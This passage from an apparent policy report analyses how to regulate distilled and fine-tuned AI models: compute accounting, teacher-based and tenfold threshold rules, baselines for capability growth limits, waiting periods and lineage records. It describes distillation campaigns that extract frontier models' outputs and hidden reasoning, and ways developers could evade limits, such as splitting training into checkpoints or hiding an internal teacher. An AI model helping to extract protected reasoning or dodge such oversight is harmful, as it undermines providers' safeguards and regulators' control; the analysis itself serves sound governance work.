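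A model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it can include steps that the final answer omits. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of how cyber skills transfer from teacher to student. One student was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and an identical student was trained only on what users see, including summaries of the reasoning. The student with the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computation tested, and the other student did better when both had less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Hiding a teacher's reasoning therefore removes only part of what a student can learn from the teacher.

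A teacher can also contribute without writing anything that the student copies. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used Claude to grade its models' answers, filter training data and write practice tasks, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A rule that defines a student by the text it trained on would not cover grading.

### How close a student can get

Busbridge and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The student's loss followed

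L_S = L_T + M × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

where L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, N_S the student's parameters and D_S the number of tokens on which it learned from the teacher. The other letters, apart from M, are fitted constants. M depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss that the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The formula fits the results to within about 1%.

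The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with equal losses produce equally good students even if one is much larger. An inspector could therefore predict a student's quality better from the teacher's loss than from its parameter count or compute.

A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder to imitate, and past some point the student loses more from imitating them poorly than it gains from their higher quality. The gap is in learning capacity, which depends on training as well as size. A rule that assumed every increase in the teacher's compute transfers more to the student would be wrong for small students.

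A regulator can't treat the teacher's ability as a cap on the student's. Some students in the study had a lower loss than their teachers, although the formula, with its positive constants, always predicts a higher loss for the student. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a related technique from reinforcement learning, kickstarting, in which trained agents demonstrate a task to a new one. With several specialist teachers, the new agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and went on to outperform it by 42.2%.

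Distillation is also limited as a way to save compute. With enough text or compute, ordinary training does at least as well, though the amount needed grows with the size of the student. If the developer also has to train the teacher, a single student always ends up with a higher loss than if the same total compute had gone into training it the ordinary way. Distillation is efficient when the teacher has already been trained or has other uses.

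These experiments measured loss, using one collection of English web text, the teacher's full output probabilities, and models far smaller than those at the frontier. They provide little evidence about the case that most worries regulators, in which a company fine-tunes a finished model on a frontier model's reasoning.

### The compute that a student's total omits

Busbridge and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of distillation. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter to process a token, it becomes

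total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The terms are the student's training, the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student's text, and the teacher's own training. Researchers include or omit the second and third terms according to what they want to compare. A regulator would face the same choice.

As an invented example, suppose a student with 8 billion parameters is trained on 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 400 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

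| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 8.5 × 10²³ |
| Student's and teacher's training, with stored probabilities | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Everything | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

The largest figure is almost 800 times the smallest, and the student passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ only if the teacher's training counts. The EU recital that includes synthetic data generation seems to cover running the teacher, but it does not mention the teacher's training. A developer that buys answers from another company may be unable to estimate even the compute used to run the teacher, because it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has.

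The same omission affects costs in dollars. DeepSeek reported that training one of its models cost $5.6 million. Three U.S. agencies object that this figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Counting the teacher's training in full would overcorrect. Full counting makes sense for a fine-tuned model, because it contains all of its parent's weights. But a student that learned from 5,000 answers has taken only a little of what the teacher can do, and thousands of other students may have used the same teacher. A fair share of the teacher's training would depend on how much the student gained, which can be measured only by testing.

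### Covering every student of a covered teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two rules for distilled models. The first covers a student whenever its teacher's compute exceeds the legal threshold, however little compute the student used. New York's deleted distillation clause was similar, but applied only to students that cost more than $5 million.

Nobody needs to estimate a saving under the teacher rule, but the number of models it would cover is a weakness. Pistillo and Villalobos think enforcement would be manageable because fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. But those organisations are the developers of possible teachers, and the rule would regulate the developers of student models. Pistillo and Villalobos concede in a footnote that the techniques are cheap and that six people built one of their examples, Orca, a model that learned from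 ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The rule also stops after one generation. If a covered teacher's student falls below the threshold and then teaches another model, the rule does not cover that last model through its teacher. Extending coverage to every later generation would close the gap, but it could subject a trivial model to duties because of an ancestor several generations back. It would be better to cover a descendant when testing shows at least a minimum gain in ability.

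### Lowering the threshold tenfold

The other proposal, the tenfold rule, would divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute. Pistillo and Villalobos assume a factor of up to ten. The European threshold would then fall to 10²⁴ FLOP for any distilled model.

The evidence for ten is a mixture of different quantities:

- Orca used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT, a small language model, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT.
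- DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT, a factor of about 1.7.
- MiniMA used 50 times less compute than its teacher.
- Kickstarting took about ten times fewer steps.
- Reincarnation, which reuses earlier reinforcement learning agents, saved 10 to 15 times the compute when matching the earlier agent and 2 to 5 times when surpassing it.

Some of these compare model sizes, and others compare compute or training steps. A student ten times smaller than its teacher needs a tenth of the compute only if it trains on as many tokens, and it can replace the teacher only if it performs as well. The chart in Pistillo and Villalobos compares distilled and ordinary models at equal performance, which is the right comparison for the rule. The best distilled models used 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Applying that reduction would lower the European threshold to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

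The work of Busbridge and colleagues suggests that no single constant can account for the compute distillation saves, because the saving shrinks as the student trains for longer and eventually disappears. For students of 10 billion parameters or more and total compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, they project that the best plan divides the compute equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Counting only the student's training would then understate the total by a factor of three.

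The table applies both rules to some invented cases, using the European threshold.

| Student's compute (FLOP) | Teacher's compute (FLOP) | Teacher rule | Tenfold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹, a model that sorts emails | 3 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10²³, a capable small model | 3 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Covered |
| 1.7 × 10²⁴, Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 answers | 9 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Covered |

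The tenfold rule would miss small, capable models, which distillation is best at producing. It also lowers the threshold for the whole model after any use of distillation, so 5,000 answers would be enough to change the status of Qwen3-8B. The teacher rule is the better starting point, if it sets a minimum for the amount of teacher output or the resulting gain.

### Several teachers, and text already in circulation

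Few developers need to rely on one teacher. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of taking the best capabilities of each American frontier model. The teacher rule is easy to apply to a student with several teachers, since one covered teacher is enough. A growth limit is harder to apply, because a growth ratio needs a single parent in the denominator. A student that learned coding from one teacher and chemistry from another might not exceed either teacher in that teacher's speciality, but could still combine skills that nobody has assessed together.

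Comparing a student with its teacher is misleading even when it has only one teacher. A student that equals a frontier teacher has a growth ratio of 1, yet it may lack every safeguard that made the teacher acceptable to release. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. It would be safer to measure the student's growth from the parent that supplied its weights, such as Qwen2.5-72B in the Shanghai project. A student trained from scratch needs its own assessment.

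Chatbot text on the web makes lineage even less clear. A developer that trains on recent web pages takes in a lot of this text, usually without knowing which chatbots wrote it. If any exposure counted, its model would be a student of every popular model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that a ban on distillation is technically unenforceable because anyone with access to a model's outputs can turn them into training data. A rule that merely attached duties to distillation would face the same difficulty, though it could still reach developers that keep honest records.

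Contracts don't solve the problem either. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) explains that AI outputs lack copyright in the United States, where the law requires a human author. A provider's terms of use bind its customers but not someone who later buys the outputs from a data broker. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes such a trade, in which developers buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. It also cites a report that an American model, Thinking Machines' Inkling, drew some of its early training data from other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi had learned from American models since mid-2025, as the U.S. agencies allege, Inkling would descend from those models too.

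A workable definition would probably count the teacher's outputs that a developer generated, collected or bought for training, and exclude those that a general web crawl happened to pick up. Developers could abuse that exemption by arranging for someone to publish the outputs first. A minimum number of tokens would also be an unreliable measure of risk, since a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a valuable skill. With this definition, honest developers would still know what to record.

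### A teacher that nobody releases

A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it inside the company, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call the hidden model "incognito", and their teacher rule would explicitly cover its student. They note that this works only if regulators verify compute reports poorly or fail to look for models that companies don't deploy externally.

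A developer can have legitimate reasons for keeping a teacher in-house. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The expense of a large teacher is easier to justify if it trains several students or helps with research. Evidence from Busbridge and colleagues suggests that a developer that trains a teacher solely to make one student would get a better result by spending the whole budget on the student. A regulator could reasonably ask why a company had trained a teacher for only one student.

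An unreleased teacher may have no authorised scope from which to measure a student's growth. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model was about half a year of progress ahead of its strongest released one, by the company's version of the Epoch index. A student of such a model could inherit abilities that no outside assessor had seen. The rule could require developers to assess a teacher before using it to train anything for release. Failing that, it could set the student's limit relative to the last assessed model.

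### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 US and Chinese officials disagreed over whether a Chinese company had distilled an American model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it approached the performance of Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation "entirely unfounded". Moonshot attributed K3's gains to original changes in its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

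ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts about the American claim because Fable came out on 1 July and K3's preview on 16 July, and 15 days may not have been enough. The Standard's report that the U.S. government had Fable withdrawn about a month before K3's launch weakens this objection, since the model must have been available earlier.

Anthropic's September figures are a better reason for caution. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but the campaigns it describes in detail targeted its Opus models. Zhipu is the only company it names as pursuing Fable, and Zhipu gave up. This supports the general charge that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs more than the specific charge about Fable. Moonshot's explanation could also be partly true, because a developer can improve its architecture and distil at the same time.

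Anthropic's counts cover different periods for different companies:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

They add up to about 190 million, twelve times the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies often used intermediaries that hid who was asking.

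The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a student learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already harvested, and some of Moonshot's were requests from its own customers that it had passed to Claude. The volume of text is also small compared with pretraining. If each of Alibaba's exchanges held 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they came to about 300 billion tokens. Training a model the size of Qwen3-8B on all of them would add less than 1% to its training compute, too little to trigger either the European one-third test or a 15% rule.

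#### How much distillation explains

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Chinese government encourages the technique for manufacturing but does not tell companies to distil American models. A U.S. official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

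Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefit of distillation is uneven. It can be massive where a developer has no training pipeline of its own for a skill, but much other distillation is routine use of a model to process and refine existing data. This account fits the experiments better than any single estimate of the share of progress due to distillation, and it is another reason to test a growth limit skill by skill.

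#### Whether providers can stop it

Providers have made distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a fall in harvested data of around 90 to 99%. OpenAI found that attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

There are signs that these safeguards are affecting Chinese developers. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date, partly because of the safeguards, according to one of The Business Times' anonymous sources. New American limits on overseas computing could separately delay the release into 2027.

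RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil, even if they raise the cost considerably or make students much worse, and that governments might need broader policies. RAND published it in September, before the latest results from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those results show that the defences can work better than a sceptic might have expected, but they don't address the incentives. According to The Business Times, Moonshot responded to the tighter controls by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. A developer needs only one strong teacher with weaker protection, and if that teacher's weights are public, the developer can run the model on its own machines and train on the full output probabilities.

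## Setting the permitted increase and treating large jumps

A measure becomes a limit only when the rule also states which earlier model to compare with, how large an increase to permit, and what happens to a model that exceeds that increase. A careless choice of the earlier model can make the permitted increase meaningless, whatever its size.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a rule lets each derived model have up to a third more training compute than its immediate parent. Starting from a root model, developers make five models in a row, each with 30% more compute than the one before. All five pass, but the fifth has 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times the root model's compute. If the same limit applied relative to the root model instead, only the first of the five would pass.

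Measuring from the most recent fully assessed ancestor is a middle option. The table covers the case where the root had a full assessment and any model over the limit gets one too.

| Derived model | Compute (root = 1) | Ratio to immediate parent | Ratio to root | Ratio to last assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30, passes | 1.30, passes | 1.30, passes |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.30, passes | 1.69, exceeds | 1.69, exceeds; assessed |
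| 3 | 2.20 | 1.30, passes | 2.20, exceeds | 1.30, passes |
| 4 | 2.86 | 1.30, passes | 2.86, exceeds | 1.69, exceeds; assessed |
| 5 | 3.71 | 1.30, passes | 3.71, exceeds | 1.30, passes |

A developer acting alone can easily evade a limit measured from the immediate parent. A company that wants to triple a model's compute can save the weights at four points during training and call each saved version a new model. Each has about 32% more compute than the one before, so each passes, and the final weights are the same as if the company had trained without stopping. A stricter limit of 5% per step would only increase the number of saved versions needed to 23.

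Measuring from the root prevents this but is too rigid for a long chain. Once one model in the chain exceeds the limit, every later model does too, even one made by fine-tuning a thoroughly tested parent for an afternoon. The root may also be years old, and its developer may never have published its compute or tested it for the dangers that now matter.

The last assessed model is therefore the better baseline, but it needs a few supporting rules:

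- Only a full assessment should move the baseline. If a quick retest also moved it, a chain could climb indefinitely on quick retests.
- An assessment should pass to a model's descendants but not to its siblings, since two models fine-tuned from one parent may have little in common beyond that parent.
- For a merged model, the baseline should be the latest assessed ancestor that all the merged versions share.
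- A model with no assessed ancestor has no baseline and needs an assessment of its own.

### Checkpoints by effective compute

AI companies have already tried similar rules on their own models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its September 2023 framework for managing catastrophic risk, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a target of testing at every sixfold rise.

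Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute needed to produce the same model with an older, fixed set of methods. If a developer doubles both its actual compute and the efficiency of its methods, effective compute rises fourfold. The measure includes some of the algorithmic progress that a count of operations leaves out, but a developer has to estimate it from the model's performance. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a twofold rise in effective compute corresponds to about 2.5 months of progress at the frontier, a fourfold rise to 5 months and a sixfold rise to 6.5 months.

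These were triggers for testing, and a fourfold rise did not by itself stop anything. Anthropic set its warning signs early so that a model below them would be unlikely to reach the dangerous level before the next test. The jump from GPT-4o to o3, equivalent to very roughly 80 times the training compute, would have passed three fourfold checkpoints. A developer following the rule would have had to test at least twice between those two models.

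In October 2024 Anthropic revised the policy to require a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model still met that standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold, but it now also did so after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation (the effort made in testing to bring out a model's best performance). The second criterion covers cases where an assessment goes out of date without any change to the weights, because people have learned to get more out of the same model.

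OpenAI and Anthropic now rely less on these numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the twofold rule and relies on judgement about whether a new or updated model could plausibly reach a dangerous threshold. Its examples include distilled models whose capability rises unexpectedly. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, as working mainly on a regular schedule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, and on internal models that it thinks could pose significant additional risk.

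Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer candour about the constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

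Anthropic's argument about incentives applies to any growth limit. The more a developer loses by exceeding the limit, the less anyone should rely on the developer's own measurement of whether it has done so.

### Growth per step and growth per year

A limit on each step restrains yearly growth only if developers take the same number of steps each year. The best evidence that the pace can change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

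The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year, but it changed its view on bottlenecks several times during the work and may have missed some.

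Suppose a rule permits 7 index points per step and a developer improves by 14 points a year, which takes two steps. If its progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, it gains about 27 points a year and needs four steps, one every three months. Each step is lawful, so the rule does not slow the acceleration. Steps that close together are realistic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026.

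METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, so a limit on actual compute, whether per step or per year, would have barely detected it.

The finding also shows a weakness in testing at fixed intervals. A six-month gap between reports allows 7 points of unexamined growth at 14 points a year, and more than 13 at the faster pace. A trigger based on effective compute would have prompted tests sooner as progress sped up, because developers would have reached each fourfold increase sooner. Anthropic switched to fixed intervals a few months after the acceleration began. It would be safer to require a new assessment after a set amount of growth or a set time, whichever comes first.

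#### Limits on speed

A rule can limit yearly growth directly. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is based on speed, although crossing it imposes duties and doesn't prohibit anything. The threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. METR found roughly two years' progress in one, which is very close to that wording, but it used a later comparison period. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

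METR's formal finding is more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

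A speed threshold is a poor basis for penalties if evaluators with that much access can say only that a crossing is plausible. The obvious legal line is a doubling, which falls near the middle of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Outsiders have even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The acceleration is also harder to see in released models alone.

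A limit in points would be easier to apply than a limit on how fast scores rise relative to the past. A rule could prohibit a developer's best model from scoring more than a set number of points above the best model the developer had fully assessed twelve months earlier. An inspector would then need only two scores, without having to estimate a historical trend.

Such a limit would have to cover successors trained from scratch as well as derived models, or a developer that had used up its allowance would start a new root model. It should also apply only near the frontier. A small company that fine-tunes a three-year-old open model might gain 30 points in a month and still have only capabilities that others had already assessed and sold.

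### An illustrative scheme with three tiers

Sorting capability increases into three tiers by size would be more practical than using a single threshold, which would force a rule to treat a slightly improved model as either unchanged or wholly new. The scheme below is an illustration and does not come from any law or company policy. It uses a frozen version of the Epoch index and a separate set of tests for dangerous capabilities, with the last fully assessed model as the baseline.

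| Change since the last fully assessed model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 points, and no clear rise on a dangerous-capability test | The model inherits the assessment, and its developer records the change |
| 4 to 10 points, or a clear rise on a dangerous-capability test | The developer retests the skills and safeguards that may have changed; the baseline stays where it was |
| More than 10 points | The model counts as new and needs a full assessment, after which it becomes the baseline |

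The lower line has to exceed the measurement error. If each score is uncertain by roughly 1.6 points either way, as o3's is, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 2.3 points either way. A measured rise of 4 points is therefore probably real. Where to set the upper line is a matter of judgement. It equals between eight and nine months of recent frontier progress, and a regulator could reasonably set it lower for a parent that nearly failed its assessment. A fourfold rise in effective compute comes to about 6 points, so Anthropic's old checkpoint would fall in the middle tier.

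Three Anthropic models show how a model's treatment depends on which earlier model it is compared with. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, Claude 3.6 Sonnet 132.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.5. Their identical pretraining losses suggest but do not prove that they share a base model. If each was derived from the one before and the first had a full assessment, the second inherits that assessment because it scores only 2.9 points higher. The third would need a retest if compared with its immediate parent, which it exceeds by 7.6 points, but it counts as new because it is 10.5 points above the last assessed model.

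The test for dangerous capabilities is included to detect narrow fine-tuning, which the overall index can miss. The hypothetical chemistry model would need a retest on that ground alone.

#### Finding the tier without testing everything

A developer cannot know which tier a model belongs to until someone has tested it, and fully testing every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face would be impractical. A workable rule would start from facts the developer already knows. It could presume that the parent's assessment also covers the new model if the added compute is small, the training used neither large-scale reinforcement learning nor outputs from a stronger model, and the data did not concern a listed dangerous subject. Other models would go through a short screening test. The presumption would sometimes be wrong, so a regulator would need the power to test any model it had reason to doubt.

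The top tier also gives developers a reason to make the large jumps that the rule is meant to discourage. A full assessment may cost about the same for a rise of 11 points as for one of 40, so a developer that expects to cross the line anyway would save money by accumulating improvements into a single jump. Anthropic's early policy avoided this by requiring tests during training. A growth limit could do the same by requiring a test at every further 10 points or fourfold rise in effective compute.

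### Assessing a large jump as a new model

For most derived models, a large jump should lead to a full assessment that gives no credit for the parent's results. The assessor tests the whole range of dangerous capabilities, checks whether the parent's safeguards still work, and considers who will be able to use the model. This is proportionate because a harmless model can pass however far it exceeds its parent. A fixed cap, by contrast, might put a small company with an unusual product out of business.

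However, an assessment restrains developers only if someone can act on a bad result. Mowshowitz, reviewing Amodei's proposals for legislation, points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release and that the difficulty is attaching consequences to the tests and audits. Under Amodei's plan, a government agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches.

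A gate before release does not cover the period when a developer is using the model internally, which can be when a large jump matters most. Assessors may also lack tests difficult enough for a model far beyond its parent. The larger the jump, the less earlier work they can reuse, and the longer a proper assessment is likely to take.

### A fixed ceiling on further training

A ceiling avoids both problems by forbidding the training itself. The most specific example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run (further training after pretraining) above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would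 have to be reported in advance and could be monitored.

Without the separate limit on post-training, a developer could apply nearly 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning to one of today's strongest models. That is several times the amount used to produce the first reasoning models.

The ceiling on post-training does not depend on the parent's size. It allows about 6% more compute for Qwen3-8B and about 0.03% more for a parent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Like SB 1047's fixed threshold for fine-tuning, it becomes a smaller share of the parent's compute as models grow.

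The treaty's limit is low enough that it would have narrowly forbidden the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek's technical report on the parent, DeepSeek-V3, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. If the reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute, the figure Khatri and colleagues give, it took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would also have forbidden the parent, by a wide margin.

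Such low numbers make sense only for the treaty's purpose of stopping general progress towards superintelligence. As a limit on derived models, they are too strict because they would prevent much ordinary commercial training, and too loose because the chemistry model's 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP would not need reporting. A per-run ceiling also brings back the problem of chains, unless inspectors add up all the runs on the same weights.

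Algorithmic progress would weaken this ceiling, as it does any fixed compute threshold. The draft treaty addresses this by also restricting research into better training methods and letting its technical body change the thresholds. Both provisions require far more of governments than a growth limit would.

A ceiling's main advantage is that it requires no agreement on a parent, a baseline or a test. A ceiling on capability would lose much of that simplicity. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, but Tech Trenches observes that the company's accompanying post specified no number, timetable or enforcement body.

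### A waiting period

A delay lets a developer make a large jump but makes it wait before using the new model to build later ones. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next, and would keep the cycle in which AI speeds up AI research from accelerating unchecked.

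Anthropic's 14-day version covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier, but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. The company may lengthen the period. Separately, it has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This slows the next model directly instead of limiting the tools that researchers may use. Anthropic moved staff to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times.

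At Anthropic's recent pace, the difference between a 14-day and a 90-day wait is considerable. One of the three unreleased models finished training in July, and another in September or October. With a 14-day wait, Anthropic could have started using the July model for capability research by mid-August at the latest. Waiting 90 days would have delayed this until October, too late for the July model to contribute much to the later one.

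#### How much time a wait buys

The total delay may still be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

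Suppose AI's contribution to the speed of research doubles every year. A model from 60 days ago then gives 2^(−60/365), or about 89%, of the speed the newest would give, so a 60-day wait reduces that speed by about 11%. A 14-day wait reduces it by less than 3%.

Amodei has written that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposal would not provide that much time. Extending the line through their two results suggests that a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. This estimate is rough and relies on a single model of the future, which assumes rapid acceleration. The reason for the small effect doesn't depend on the exact figures, though. A wait restrains progress only to the extent that the newest model is better than the last permitted one, so it works best after a large jump.

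#### Whether outsiders can check it

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The company also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The objection is only partly convincing for the pretraining delay, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. Some postponement therefore very probably happened.

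It is much stronger when applied to the 14 days. Anthropic draws the line between capability research and exempt safety research, and the two overlap. For example, if a new model fixes a fault in the code that runs training, it helps both safety experiments and the next frontier model. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but Tech Trenches finds no commitment in the essay to check the 14 days or to publish a log of what the new model worked on. A legal waiting period would need at least such a log, open to evaluators working inside the company.

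#### Whether rivals gain

Anthropic itself used to make this objection. In February 2026, Jared Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). In June, the company said it would slow down only if other laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a halt by one company would only change who led, according to Tom's Hardware. The November measures drop that condition, though they also restrict much less than a halt would.

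Waiting still puts a developer at a disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker notes that Google brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law would remove most of this disadvantage by making every American frontier developer wait. Tech Trenches replies that a large, newly listed company can handle the testing, the evaluators and the wait far more easily than a company still trying to reach the frontier. The wait is probably the lightest of these burdens for a challenger, because waiting does little harm to a developer whose models are not yet good enough to speed up its research.

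A national law would not bind developers in China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 60-day wait really set American developers back four months, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, unless Chinese progress also slowed. In response, Amodei proposes keeping export controls on chips and seeking coordination with China on safety. The objection is therefore a serious one against a long mandatory wait, but a weak one against a wait of 14 days.

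#### Which derived models would have to wait

A waiting period also needs a baseline for deciding which updates must wait. If every new version of a model restarted the waiting period, a developer could hardly correct a fault in a model that its own researchers were using. But if only newly pretrained models had to wait, a developer could take a model that had finished its wait, improve it greatly with reinforcement learning, and use the result the same day. One option is to apply the threshold from the top tier of the illustrative scheme. A derived model more than 10 points above the last fully assessed one would wait as a new model does, and smaller updates could go into use immediately.

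## Establishing which model a system was derived from

A limit on growth from the last assessed ancestor requires knowing which model that ancestor is. The developer usually knows, so a rule would start by requiring the developer to declare it. Tests on the models themselves are for cases where the declaration is missing or in doubt.

### The declared record

A useful lineage record could be short. For each derived model, it would give:

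- the parent or parents, by exact version, and the last ancestor that had a full assessment;
- the method, such as fine-tuning, merging, expansion or distillation;
- the compute used at each stage, with reinforcement learning listed separately;
- the sources of the training data, including any model whose outputs the developer generated, collected or bought;
- a cryptographic hash of the parent's weights and another of the new model's weights, with a date.

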